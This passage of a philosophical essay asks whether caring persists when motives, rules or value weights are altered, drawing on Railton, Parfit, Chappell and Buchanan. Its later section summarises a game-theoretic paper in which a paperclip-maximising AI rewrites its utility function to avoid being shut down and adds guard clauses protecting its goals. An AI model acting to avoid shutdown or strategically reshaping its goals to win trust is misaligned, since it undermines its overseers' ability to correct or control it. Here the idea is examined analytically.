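In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton applies the distinction between a standard and a procedure, as in the lifeguard's case, to consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever one does the most good. "Subjective" consequentialism is the view that people should always deliberate by trying to work out the consequences of their choices. "Objective" consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it does in fact do the most good, however the person came to choose it. Railton thinks some philosophers confuse the two when they hold that a genuine consequentialist must try to work out the consequences of every choice. Someone who accepts only the objective view can use whatever way of deciding works best.

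Often it is better not to deliberate at all. In an emergency there is no time, and trivial choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, aren't worth the time. Working out how long to deliberate would also take deliberation, and so on without end, so at some point everyone relies on habit. Thinking about an action can also make it harder to carry out. Railton mentions a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he ponders whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker who mustn't reflect on the value of keeping her concentration.

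Someone who has trained himself to rush to help will sometimes do so when, with a moment's thought, he would have done something else. But nobody can train a habit that operates in exactly the cases where speed is best, and without the habit he would go wrong more often. Railton thinks an act can still be wrong when it comes from a good habit, so the man acts wrongly on these occasions even though he has the best habit he could have.

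The same applies to care if we replace the good in general with the good of the people one cares about. A doctor can want her patients to do well and follow a rule that never mentions their welfare. But a doctor could also follow that rule because she likes rules, or because the hospital fines people who break it. What would make following the rule a way of acting on her care?

### The counterfactual condition

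Railton's example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. After working at this for a long time, he enjoys becoming absorbed in play and wins more. He now plays partly for the sake of playing, but he would have given up the programme if his tennis hadn't improved. He isn't fooling himself, since he knows that he wants to win and can say so. He has learned to treat the thought that only winning matters as a sign that his old trouble is coming back.

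Railton then describes two husbands. John explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this. When Juan is asked the same thing about his wife, Linda, he says that he loves her, that he even likes her, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. He gives a more general answer only when a friend presses him about the needier people he could be helping. He then says that the world is better for having close relationships like theirs, although nobody can always put family first.

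Juan doesn't usually act in order to do what is right. But he "would seek to lead a different sort of life" if he thought his own morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition, because it concerns what Juan would do in circumstances that may never arise. Put more exactly, a person who has a deeper standard and a settled way of living meets the condition if two things are true of her:

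- She can act from the motives and habits that belong to her way of living, without having the standard in mind.
- If her way of living stopped meeting the standard, she would try to live differently.

The condition applies to a way of living as a whole, not to each act. Juan and his wife, Linda, live in different places and meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton asks us to suppose that the well would have done more good and that Juan knows this. By Railton's standard, Juan does the wrong thing when he goes to Linda. But if he were the kind of person who would have stayed at home and donated the fare, he would have been less devoted to her, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and he might have done less good over his life. So acting wrongly in this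 case gives him no reason to change the kind of husband he is.

Meeting the condition also depends on what Juan notices. He can respond only to what he believes about his life, and he could be wrong for years. Railton accepts this and says that people can try to meet the condition but can't guarantee success.

In the doctor's case, the standard is her patients' good. If she would try to drop the triage rule on learning that it served them badly, then her care explains why she still has the rule, even on days when she scores forty people thinking only about the scores.

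### Love with conditions attached

Linda might want to know what Juan would do if their marriage stopped being good for the world. Railton's solution moves the concern for the general good out of Juan's motives and into a background disposition that governs his relationships. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this disposition is itself the problem. Part of what makes a relationship a friendship is the terms on which people would enter and leave it, and a person who would leave whenever the general good required it is not a friend.

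They compare such a person to an ambitious philosopher who befriends a famous professor to advance his career. He has become properly fond of the professor, and he isn't thinking about jobs when he visits. But most people would not want a friend like him, because he would give up the friendship if it stopped being useful.

Railton had answered a version of this objection in a footnote eleven years earlier. He says that anyone who thinks Juan's commitment is deficient because it is conditional has to show that conditions of this particular kind would destroy his relationship with Linda. Moral character often matters to people's commitments, because we love people partly for the sort of people they are and want our commitments to suit the sort of people we hope to be. The conditions on Juan's commitment come from his moral character, and Linda may well love him for that character.

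Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, take a middle position. They agree that something is wrong between the philosopher and the professor, but think something is right too, since the philosopher really does care about the professor and might have to work hard to stop. They also note that ordinary friendships come with conditions. You might drop a friend who turned out to be a serial killer, and nobody thinks this makes your present friendships false. Moral conditions that have nothing to do with the friend's conduct can also be acceptable. For example, in the days before long-distance communication, an epidemiologist who may have to leave for a distant country at short notice can have a good friend who knows this. They probably won't buy a house together, but they can enjoy each other's company and help each other.

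Baker and Maguire find the conditions under which someone would give up a friendship less troubling the more general they are. Someone who would leave one friend for a slight gain elsewhere seems a poor friend, much more so than someone who would give up close friendships only if friendship in general had become indefensible. They still don't think consequentialism can account for everything we owe to each other and to ourselves. They describe a woman who loves working on education policy and is bored by finance, but calculates that she could do slightly more good by managing a hedge fund and giving the money away. They think a theory that required her to switch would cut her off from her own life.

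This dispute is about friendship, which requires more than care. If Juan left Linda for the sake of the world, he would have failed her as a husband, but he might never stop wanting her life to go well. So even if Cocking and Oakley are right that he isn't a real friend to her, he may still care about her.

The doctor is also in a better position than Juan. His commitment to Linda depends on the good of other people, so Linda has something to worry about. The doctor's commitment to a triage rule depends on the good of the patients she uses it on, and she would abandon only the rule. A patient who found this out would have nothing to complain about and would probably be relieved.

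### A desire that does good and wishes harm

Someone could meet the counterfactual condition and still lack care. In *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, Chappell (2017) imagines a woman called Sophu, whose deepest goal is everyone's welfare. She pursues it through a monitor, a background mechanism in her mind that gives her whatever desires will do the most good and removes them when they stop doing good. She acts only on the desires it gives her, and the monitor itself never moves her to act.

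A demon then threatens to torture a whole population of innocent people unless Sophu comes to want their suffering for its own sake. Her monitor gives her the desire, and the people are spared. If the demon died tomorrow, she would lose the desire. So Sophu meets the condition perfectly, even though she wants innocent people to suffer. As Chappell puts it, we have to distinguish what a desire is *for* from what its existence depends on, which in Sophu's case is its doing good.

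Chappell objects that such a desire is not *fitting*. It is fitting to admire what is admirable and to want what is good, whatever rewards or punishments someone attaches to having those attitudes. A defender of Sophu can say that her deepest commitments are still kind, and Chappell grants that something fitting remains in her. But if caring about people is wanting their good, as Arpaly and Schroeder think, then the desires that move Sophu include no care for these people. Helm's account also counts against her, because she would presumably be disappointed to hear that they were safe. Only Frankfurt's account offers much support for saying that she cares, since she might refuse to accept her malice as her own, though the demon might not allow that.

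The condition therefore can't be the whole test, because it covers only whether care would still correct a person's habits. We also need to look at what the person wants now. If we had to say whether the ambitious philosopher or Sophu cares about the person in front of them, we would pick the philosopher, because his fondness is real even though it depends on a selfish goal. Sophu's goal is generous, but the malice that depends on it is real too.

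Chappell distinguishes "motivating" dispositions, a person's basic desires for certain ends, from "guiding" dispositions, the habits, rules of thumb and patterns of attention that steer her towards those ends. Because people have limited time and mental capacity, they need many guiding dispositions to pursue any end well. Guiding dispositions are "well-calibrated" when the acts they lead to make them worth having. Sophu's malice, by contrast, is worth having only because a demon rewards her for having it, and acting on it would make things worse.

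Chappell says the guiding dispositions a competent person needs include triggers that make the person stop and think when a situation is too strange or complicated for their usual habits. Edit B changes one of the doctor's guiding dispositions and leaves the doctor's desires as they were. This is a much safer kind of change than the demon's, but it matters whether the edit also removes the triggers.

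### Good motives and the acts they lead to

An act that comes from a good disposition can still be a bad act, so a doctor who has accepted a rule out of care cannot be sure that whatever she does under it is caring. Parfit (1984) shows this in *Reasons and Persons* with a series of cases in which people have excellent reasons to keep a motive that leads them to act badly by their own standards.

Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work so hard that she collapses from exhaustion and is depressed for a while afterwards. Kate thinks that what is best for her is whatever makes her happiest, and that it is irrational to do what she knows will be worse for her, so she believes she acts irrationally whenever she overworks. She could work less, but she would do so only if she cared much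 less about her books, and then she would find writing boring and be less happy on the whole. Parfit uses the term "rational irrationality" for this situation, in which it is rational for Kate to keep the desire but irrational to do some of what it makes her do.

In the moral version, Clare is a consequentialist who loves her child, and she gives him some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She thinks this is wrong, but she also thinks it would be wrong to make herself stop loving him, because people with such love do more good overall than people without it. Parfit also imagines a more extreme version, in which she saves her child's life and leaves several strangers to die. She might wish her love would switch off when more lives were at stake, but human beings can't love their children like that, and the strangers would be dead before she could talk herself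 out of loving him. Parfit calls what she does blameless wrongdoing.

Kate and Clare both know what they are doing, and both meet Railton's condition. If love for one's children generally did more harm than good, Clare would have reason to try to change, and as a conscientious consequentialist she presumably would try. But she can't say that saving her son was the right act because it came from the right love.

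She could say so on roughly the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a close variant of this principle. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep an agreement even when you would gain by breaking it, on the ground that trustworthy people get invited into agreements that benefit everybody. Parfit's main argument against the principle is a story about a robbery.

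### Going mad to save one's children

A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open his safe and hand over the gold inside. Unless the robber gets the gold in five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family, since they could describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it.

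In Parfit's case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", the father remembers reading the economist Thomas Schelling on the uses of irrationality and drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so please to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and begs him to go on. Neither threats nor torture can work on him now. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is unlikely to write down a number plate.

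It was plainly rational for the father to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. But what he does under the drug's influence is about as irrational as behaviour gets, so the principle is false.

Gauthier objected that the mad behaviour was rational because it was useful in convincing the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit answers this by changing the story so that the robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does. The father now has no need to prove anything, but he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. These acts are crazy and help nobody, even though they come from a disposition that it was wise to acquire and is still wise to have.

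The same is true of morality. In another of Parfit's cases, an enemy threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The man knows that the enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. He ought to agree to the film to save his children, but he acts wrongly when he later helps with the crimes.

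The father drinks the drug entirely for his children's sake, and he has a very good reason to alter his own mind. But when he hits them an hour later, his reason for drinking it doesn't make the blows caring, just as it doesn't make them rational.

In one sense, he seems to still love the children while he hits them, since he does it because they are dear to him. His concern is scrambled, meaning that it still affects his actions but makes him hurt the children instead of looking after them. A different drug might have suspended his concern, so that he sat in a corner and took no interest in anyone. Either way, most of us would say that he was a loving father who was out of his mind for an hour. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that he desired his children's good throughout and the drug disrupted the desire's effects. Helm could say, as he could about the painkillers, that an hour's gap leaves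 a lasting pattern in place. Frankfurt could compare the father to a man asleep, who hasn't given up any of his commitments.

These answers all depend on the drug wearing off after an hour. If it never did, and the father were still beating his children ten years later *because he loved them*, Helm would have no pattern left to point to, and Frankfurt would have no commitment. Arpaly and Schroeder might insist that the desire was still somewhere in his brain, but a state that never produced any of its normal effects may not be a desire for the children's good at all.

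### Who could undo the change?

While the drug lasts, the father fails Railton's condition completely. If someone told him that the robber had gone and that he was now the only danger to his children, he might well refuse an antidote *because* it would protect them. His care returns when his body clears the drug, which he doesn't control. This is why a temporary edit can be safe even if it would be terrible were it permanent. He only needs to be confident beforehand that it will end without his help and that he can't do too much damage in the meantime. Parfit has the father consider this second point. He has no gun, so the risk is small.

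A permanent edit has no such end, so if care is to correct it, the edited person must notice that something has gone wrong and try to change it. Railton's condition requires this, and the tennis player and Juan can both do it.

Some permanent edits work only if the person also gives up any monitor that would undo them. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, whatever the cost. Once his master sees that he has changed, threatening him is pointless. Chappell notes that this wouldn't work for a person with a monitor like Sophu's that looked after her own happiness. Her master would know that if he made a deadly threat, ignoring it would be disastrous for her, so her monitor would remove the disposition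 and she would give in. To be safe from him, she would have to get rid of the monitor too.

The drawback becomes clear when the master forgets himself one day and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both men die. In one version of the story in Parfit's later paper, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the former slave would soon have been free if he had handed over the coconut.

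A mother might do something similar for her son by making herself permanently unable to pay a ransom, so that nobody would think of kidnapping him. Suppose a kidnapper who hasn't heard about this takes the boy anyway. She can't pay, but she may be frantic, and would give anything else she had to get him back. No one would say she had stopped caring about him, even though her care can no longer affect whether she pays. So an edit that drops the condition needn't remove care, but it does stop care from correcting the edit's mistakes.

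The most thorough edits of this kind would also remove the person's knowledge of why she made them. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't use a Kantian morality. Anyone who wanted the best for humanity would then have reason to become a Kantian, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if people would best achieve its aims by believing some other theory. He doesn't think this refutes a theory, at least if moral theories can be straightforwardly true, because whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether believing it does good.

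Parfit is more worried about the long-term effects. Suppose everyone decided that the world would go better if people believed an improved version of ordinary morality, and hypnotists gave them this belief and made them forget the reason for it. This might work well for a century. But if circumstances then changed so that the new morality made a nuclear war more likely, nobody would see this as a reason to revise it, because nobody would remember that people had adopted it for its good effects. Parfit says the long-term results might therefore be much worse. As a precaution, he suggests that a few people should go on believing the old theory and keep the evidence of what happened.

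The hypnotised people might care about their neighbours as much as their grandparents did, and feel and want the same things on their behalf. But they would no longer follow their rules out of kindness, and they would follow them just as faithfully if the rules began to hurt people. A doctor who forgot why she used a triage rule would be in the same position, unless she still sometimes checked how her patients were doing.

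### A triage rule and a promise

As the clinic describes it, edit B preserves the doctor's fear for her patients, her wish that they recover and her determination to go on caring about them, so none of the three accounts of care gives any reason to think that she has stopped caring. She may also serve them better, if a score is a better guide than a tired doctor's instincts at the end of a shift. Sometimes the score will lead her to pass over someone who needed her first. Any rule simple enough to use in a hurry will sometimes lead to such mistakes, as it did for the man who rushed to help.

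The edit's permanence doesn't have to break the link between the rule and her care, because Railton's condition is about what a person would *try* to do. Suppose the doctor learns that her rule misses people with slow bleeding in the brain, who can breathe well and talk sensibly for an hour before they collapse. She can't go back to using her judgement, but she can tell the hospital, ask a colleague to do the sorting, or return to the clinic and ask for a better rule. If she does any of this, she still has the rule for her patients' sake. If she instead accepted the problem just because the rule was the rule, we would have to conclude that she had never cared much or that the clinic had changed more than it said. If the clinic changed only what it said it did, her care survives edit B.

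Edit D is a harder case because a caring person might well behave the same way in everyday situations. Chappell argues that someone whose only aim was to do good would usually keep a promise without considering whether to break it. When breaking it seems slightly better, she is probably mistaken, since people are biased in their own favour and tend to forget the value of a reputation for reliability. Frightened patients in particular need a doctor whose word they can trust. But Chappell's agent would break a promise if the gain were large and obvious, and one of her triggers would alert her to it. Edit D removes that trigger, so if a child stops breathing in the next room while the doctor is sitting with her frightened patient at six, she stays with the patient.

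The doctor may still care about the child even though she stays. Railton distinguishes the strength of a commitment from its structure. A man can care about his wife and his daughter each for her own sake, although one of them must come second in a conflict. Likewise, the doctor can want the child to live, for the child's own sake, and have a disposition that keeps her from acting on that wish. We would then expect her to be in anguish, shouting for a nurse from beside the bed. If she sat there calmly, satisfied that she was keeping her word, we would suspect that the promise had come to matter to her instead of the people she makes promises to.

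The edit also leaves her free to decide what to promise. Parfit's man with the bomb carries out every threat he makes, however much it harms him, but he makes a threat only when he expects to gain by it. The doctor can likewise let her care guide what she promises. After one bad evening she would start telling patients that she will come at six unless someone is in danger, and she could keep that promise and still save the child. It would be much harder to believe in a doctor who cared about others but went on making unconditional promises after seeing the harm they did. So care can survive edit D as well, but it would have to influence which promises she makes, because she will keep any promise once she has made it.

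## When does a change of weights change what an agent cares about?

After edits A, B and D, each patient still matters to the doctor as much as before. But edit C makes a stranger's good count half as much as a regular patient's, which sounds like a loss of care. A change of weights can also correct a mistake or help an agent get more of what it already wanted, and some changes don't affect what the agent does at all.

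### Weights and ratios

Suppose an agent compares outcomes by adding up how good each one is for everybody involved, with some people's good counting for more than others'. We can write this as

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here u₁ is how good the outcome is for one person, and w₁ is the weight the agent gives to that person's good. u₂ and w₂ mean the same for another person, and the dots stand for everyone else the agent takes into account, possibly including itself. The agent prefers the outcome with the highest total, U. If someone's weight is zero, the agent is indifferent to how that person fares, and if it is negative, the agent wants that person to do badly. Nobody can measure people's good this precisely, but the doctor makes rough comparisons like these whenever she decides whom to see next.

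Suppose option X gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, while option Y gives Ann 4 and Ben 8. An agent with a weight of 1 for each of them scores X at 10 and Y at 12, and chooses Y. If both weights double, the scores become 20 and 24, and the agent still chooses Y. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the highest total stays the highest and no choice changes.

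If Ann's weight stays at 1 and Ben's is cut to 0.5, X still scores 10 but Y scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the agent chooses X. Both options score 10 when Ben's weight is 0.75, and the agent chooses X below that weight and Y above it. The agent's choices depend only on the ratio between the weights.

So caring twice as much about *everything* would not change what anyone does. People who say they have come to care more about others usually mean more compared with their own comfort or money, which is a change of ratio. The same point helps to pin down edit C, in which the clinic halves the weight the doctor gives to strangers. Doubling the regulars' weight would also make strangers count half as much as regulars, and she would choose between patients in the same way. But suppose she is in bed, an hour's sleep is worth two units to her, and getting up would do a stranger three units of good. Before the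 edit, she gives herself and strangers a weight of 1 each, so she gets up. She would also get up if the clinic had doubled the regulars' weight, because the stranger's three units would still count as three. With the strangers' weight halved, they count as one and a half, and she goes back to sleep.

### Mistakes about large numbers

Sometimes a person who seems to need new weights is instead failing to add up their concern across many people. Nate Soares's essay *On Caring* describes a "care-o-meter" that evolved to deal with about 150 people and can't register the suffering of billions. Saving one life would feel about as good as saving the world. Soares concludes that prominent altruists have learned to distrust their feelings about large numbers, rather than having stronger feelings than the rest of us.

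The essay's main example is Daniel, a student whom a fundraiser approaches after an oil spill. He imagines kneeling on the beach beside one oiled bird and decides that saving it would be worth three minutes of his time, or three dollars. Then he remembers that there are many thousands of birds. He multiplies and finds that he cares about them enough to justify at least two months' hard work or fifty thousand dollars. He doesn't give the birds that much, because the same reasoning makes poverty and disease look even more urgent.

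Daniel gives each bird the same weight in the sum at the end as he did on the imaginary beach, but he now adds the birds up correctly, which he hadn't done before. An edit that made his feelings grow in proportion to the number of creatures could transform his life without changing how much any one creature mattered to him.

The bias is real. According to the essay *Scope Insensitivity*, when researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people were willing to pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. The essay gives two possible explanations for results like this. People may picture one typical victim and respond to the picture, which is Daniel's mistake. Or they may be paying for moral satisfaction, and stop once they feel they have done their duty. Multiplication wouldn't correct anything in the second case, because these people wanted a good feeling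 and already have it.

Another worry is that "mistake" is just a name for values we don't share. Wei Dai raised it in a 2009 post quoted in the discussion *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*. Most people wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, and they wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. We explain the first as boredom but treat the second as an error, called scope insensitivity, and we may have no good reason to treat them differently.

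The difference seems to be that one viewer sees the film a hundred times, whereas each of the hundred strangers has only one life. If I care about the hundredth stranger for her own sake, it is odd for her life to matter less to me because I have already rescued ninety-nine others. I may be too poor or tired to help her, but that doesn't reduce the weight I give her life.

*On On Caring*, a reply to Soares, disputes his starting point. Its writer is indifferent, other things being equal, between a world of 800 million people and one of 80 billion, so an edit that made a larger population seem better would give this writer a new value. The disagreement is mainly about whether it is good for more people to exist, and someone could be neutral about that and still want to save everyone who is already here. The writer also finds a child's death from a preventable disease far more tragic than an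 eighty-year-old's peaceful death. That needn't mean the writer gives the child more weight, since a child who dies loses many more years of life.

So multiplication corrects a person only if she starts from something she already believes about a single case, as with Daniel, who had already decided what one bird was worth.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

A person can also have good reason to act on weights that differ from the ones she uses to judge results. A teacher who thinks all her pupils matter equally, but knows that the charming ones get too much of her time, might deliberately favour the surly ones. Her *weights of evaluation*, which she uses to judge how things have gone, are still equal, but her *weights of action*, which determine what she does, favour the surly pupils. This bias serves values that haven't changed.

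In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, the economist James Buchanan described a situation in which such a bias could be useful. An altruist wants to help a person in need, who makes less effort if he expects help. Suppose the recipient gets 10 if he works, 2 if he idles without help, and 11 if he idles with help. The altruist gives up 4 if she helps. She scores each outcome by multiplying the recipient's good by the weight she gives him and subtracting whatever she gave up.

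| What happens | Recipient gets | Altruist pays | Total if his weight is 1 | Total if his weight is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He works, no help | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| He idles, no help | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| He idles, she helps | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0.4 |

If the altruist gives the recipient's welfare a weight of 1, she will help him even if he idles, because she values helping at 7 and not helping at 2. He expects this, and he prefers the 11 he gets by idling to the 10 he gets by working, so he idles, and she values the outcome at 7. If she acts on a weight of 0.4 instead, she won't help him if he idles, because helping is then worth 0.4 and not helping 0.8. He expects this too, and he prefers the 10 he gets by working to the 2 he would get by idling, so he works. That outcome is worth 10 by her original weights, so she does better by her original standard when she doesn't act on it.

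The recipient is slightly worse off, with 10 instead of 11. The altruist saves 4 and he loses 1, so the change is an improvement of 3 by her tally, which includes what she gives up. If she had cared only about him, she would have had no reason to make the change.

A weight of 0.4 also rules out too much. Helping raises the recipient's good by 9 and lowers her own by 4, so any weight below 4/9 would have stopped her from helping. But if she applied the lower weight to everyone, she would also refuse to give up 4 to spare a blameless accident victim a loss of 9. A rule that covered only people who could work and chose not to would avoid this.

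In this example, the altruist has a dilemma only if the weight she gives the recipient is between 4/9 and 4. Below that range, she doesn't want to help him when he idles. Above it, she prefers to pay and let him idle, because the extra unit he gets is worth more to her than the 4 she spends. An article in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, makes a similar point about Buchanan's own version, in which the Samaritan gets no satisfaction from the recipient's welfare and mainly wants to change his behavior. If we add enough satisfaction, the dilemma disappears.

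Within the range, more altruism makes it harder to refuse help. If the recipient idles anyway, refusing leaves the altruist worse off by her own measure, by 5 when she gives him a weight of 1 and by 14 when she gives him a weight of 2. Buchanan thought Samaritans needed "strategic courage" to accept such losses for a while. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, a formal study of his model, concludes that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage, which gives a caring person a reason to want to be unable to help a recipient who idles.

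### Ways out that leave the weights alone

An altruist may be able to commit herself to a gift without changing how much anyone matters to her. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) analyses a game in which an altruist chooses how much to give and a recipient chooses how hard to work. If the recipient moves first, he gets more money the less he works, so he works less than the altruist would like. If the altruist moves first and can't revise her gift afterwards, the recipient gains nothing by idling, and she gets the best result that her own values allow.

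Handing the decision to someone else would also work. As Sescon explains in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Buchanan proposed giving it to an agent instructed to follow rules chosen in advance. The World Bank economist Jakob Svensson (1997) suggests something similar for foreign aid in *When is foreign aid policy credible*. Donors send money where people are poorest, so governments that expect aid have little incentive to reduce poverty. Svensson argues that everyone might gain, recipients included, if donors handed part of their budget to an agency with "less aversion to poverty" than they have. The agency would supply the weights of action, while the donors would keep their weights of evaluation and could judge whether the arrangement was working.

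A strategic altruist sometimes does better by acting as if she cared more. Hagen (2003), in *Samaritan Agents?*, changes Svensson's model so that aid does more good per dollar in one country than in another. A country that invests and grows richer loses some of its aid, so it keeps only part of its gain. Donors who aren't very worried about inequality send too little to the country where aid is less productive, which leaves that country with too little reason to invest. These donors do better with an agency that is *more* concerned about inequality than they are.

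Families can also need the full weight. In Dijkstra's other case, the economist Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", a selfish son's actions can affect both his own income and his mother's. If she will share out the family's money afterwards, and gives him more when the family is richer, he does best by maximizing the family's total income. Her generosity makes him behave well, and if she stopped caring about him, he would look after only his own income.

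Whether an altruist gains a strategic advantage by acting on a lower weight depends largely on whether help replaces the recipient's own effort or makes it more productive. Sescon imagines a farmer who works four hours a day. He drops to two hours if someone gives his household more food than it needs, but works eight if he gets a tractor and training, with enough land to use them on. In the tractor case, an altruist who acted on a lower weight would gain no strategic advantage, and the farmer would go without the tractor.

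### An AI that changes its goals to be trusted

The Samaritan only has to convince the recipient that she won't pay. In some situations, though, the other side may want to know an agent's final goals, and a change in behavior alone won't satisfy them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) that this could give an advanced AI a reason to change its final goals.

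They tell a story about an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Its programmers become frightened and consider turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was powerful. So it rewrites its utility function, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to the programmers' desires. Later it sees that other people have reason to fear it too, and divides the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers and humanity. Each change is good by the AI's original standard, because it would make no paperclips if people turned it off.

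Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can't just keep its old goal and act as if it had the new one when others can inspect the goal itself. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot unless he sees the change. They think an AI would usually have a reason to change only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how other agents will treat it, and has goals that those agents can at least partly observe. An AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to change. The argument is game theory, not evidence about any existing system, but it shows that an agent can have a good instrumental reason to change what it cares about.

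The AI adopts its concern for people as a means but comes to have it as an end, not as a working bias. When it becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It even spends a lot of computing power looking for hidden code that its earlier self might have planted to switch it back. Schmidtz similarly thinks a person can acquire real concern for others for selfish reasons.

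Miller and colleagues imagine that an AI that cares only about paperclips allies with one that loves thumbtacks, and that each changes its utility function to value the two equally. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Suppose that war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while agreement would leave no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. With a weight of one half on each, war scores 10 and agreement scores 15, so both allies agree. The AI that at first cared only about paperclips now wants to get rid of them, and it chose both changes freely.

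To prevent this, the AI could include a guard clause in its first change that made it intensely averse to any later change that was worse by the original utility function. It would no longer act on the old weights from day to day, but it would still use them to decide which changes to accept. Miller and colleagues think an AI with such a clause would probably never let the weight on paperclips fall to zero.

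That conclusion seems too strong, because the guard clause protects paperclips and not the AI's *concern* for them. In one of their own examples, an AI that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips and lets the enemies know. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which is what the original AI would have wanted. If hating some paperclips can increase their number, losing interest in all of them might too, and the clause would also allow that.

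### When nobody keeps the old weights

An agent can still use its old weights to judge results, as the teacher does, or keep them in a guard clause. Someone else can also hold the old weights. A donor can keep them while an agency acts on different ones, and Miller and colleagues speak of a "conservation of preferences" when an AI gives up some of its weight on paperclips and its ally takes some on. If Ann lost half of one friend's concern and gained a little from three other people, she could be just as well looked after, although her friend would care about her less.

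If the agent no longer holds the old weights in any form, how the change came about makes no difference to what she now cares about. Suppose the Samaritan's recipient falls ill and can't work. He will get 2 without help and 11 with it. If the Samaritan still judges by a weight of 1 but acts on 0.4, she refuses to help, judges the result to be worth 2 when helping would have been worth 7, and tries to get round her own rule or find someone else to help him. She meets Railton's condition. If 0.4 has become her only weight, she refuses, scores the result at 0.8 when helping would have scored 0.4, and has nothing to regret.

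She still cares about him somewhat. If she lost 3 by helping instead of 4, she would help, because his gain of 9 counts as 3.6 to her. But she has lost part of her original concern, and what is left will no longer lead her to try to restore the rest.

### Less care and no care

In the arithmetic, less care becomes no care only when the weight reaches zero. Any positive weight, however small, will settle a choice between options that are otherwise equal, which a weight of zero never does.

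We ordinarily draw the line higher. Suppose a stranger's good counted a thousandth as much to the doctor as a regular's. She would let a stranger lose 900 units, perhaps his life, to spare a regular the loss of one unit, perhaps an evening's headache. Hardly anyone would say she cared about strangers, although many small reductions in the weight she gives them could bring her to this point without that weight ever reaching zero.

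On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, she would still care about strangers very slightly, since she would still want their good as an end. Frankfurt would probably compare her wish for their good to the desire to flick a crumb off the table, unless she minded the thought of losing that wish. Helm would ask whether she was ever afraid for a stranger or sorry when one died, and both are hard to imagine when the weight is so small.

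How much weight is enough to count as caring also depends on the relationship. A man who gave every child in the city a tenth of the weight he gave his own would be unusually generous. But if he gave his own daughter a tenth of the weight he gave her brother, people would wonder whether he loved her. So there is probably no general threshold, and "care" is vague in the way that "tall" is, though the extremes are still clear. We also can't infer how much weight an agent gives something from the amount of resources it devotes to it. In the paperclip story, the AI ends up giving paperclips only a small share of its weight, but it controls so much of the universe that it still devotes more resources to them than trillions of people would need for good lives.

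### Does the doctor still care about strangers after edit C?

Whether edit C changes her values depends on which weights the clinic alters. If she had been overestimating how much good she did for strangers, perhaps because ambulance cases are dramatic, she would need a better estimate, not a new weight. If she saved more people by concentrating on patients whose histories she knew, she could favour her regulars as a working bias. She would still be sorry to lose a stranger she could have saved, and would drop the bias if a colleague showed her that it led to more deaths.

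The clinic's offer differs from both of these because strangers would count half as much *to her*, both when she acts and when she judges the results. After the edit, when she gives a regular two units of good and leaves a stranger without three, she will think the evening went as it should.

She will still care about strangers for their own sake. Half weight is far more than a thousandth, and most people give strangers far less than half the weight they give to those they know. She will still go to a stranger whenever she can do him more than twice as much good as a regular, and she can still fear for him and want him to live when nobody will thank her. All three accounts of care allow for that. But edit C, unlike edit B, reduces the concern itself. She used to care about her patients equally, and now she doesn't. Evidence that strangers were dying for lack of her time wouldn't restore that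 equality, because she would give their deaths half weight too.

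## Which changes to itself would a goal-directed agent approve?

The doctor has a good reason to refuse edit C. She can predict that it would sometimes lead her to help a regular when she could have done more good for a stranger, which is a waste by her current weights. AI researchers have extended this reasoning to any agent with a goal and tried to prove when it holds.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

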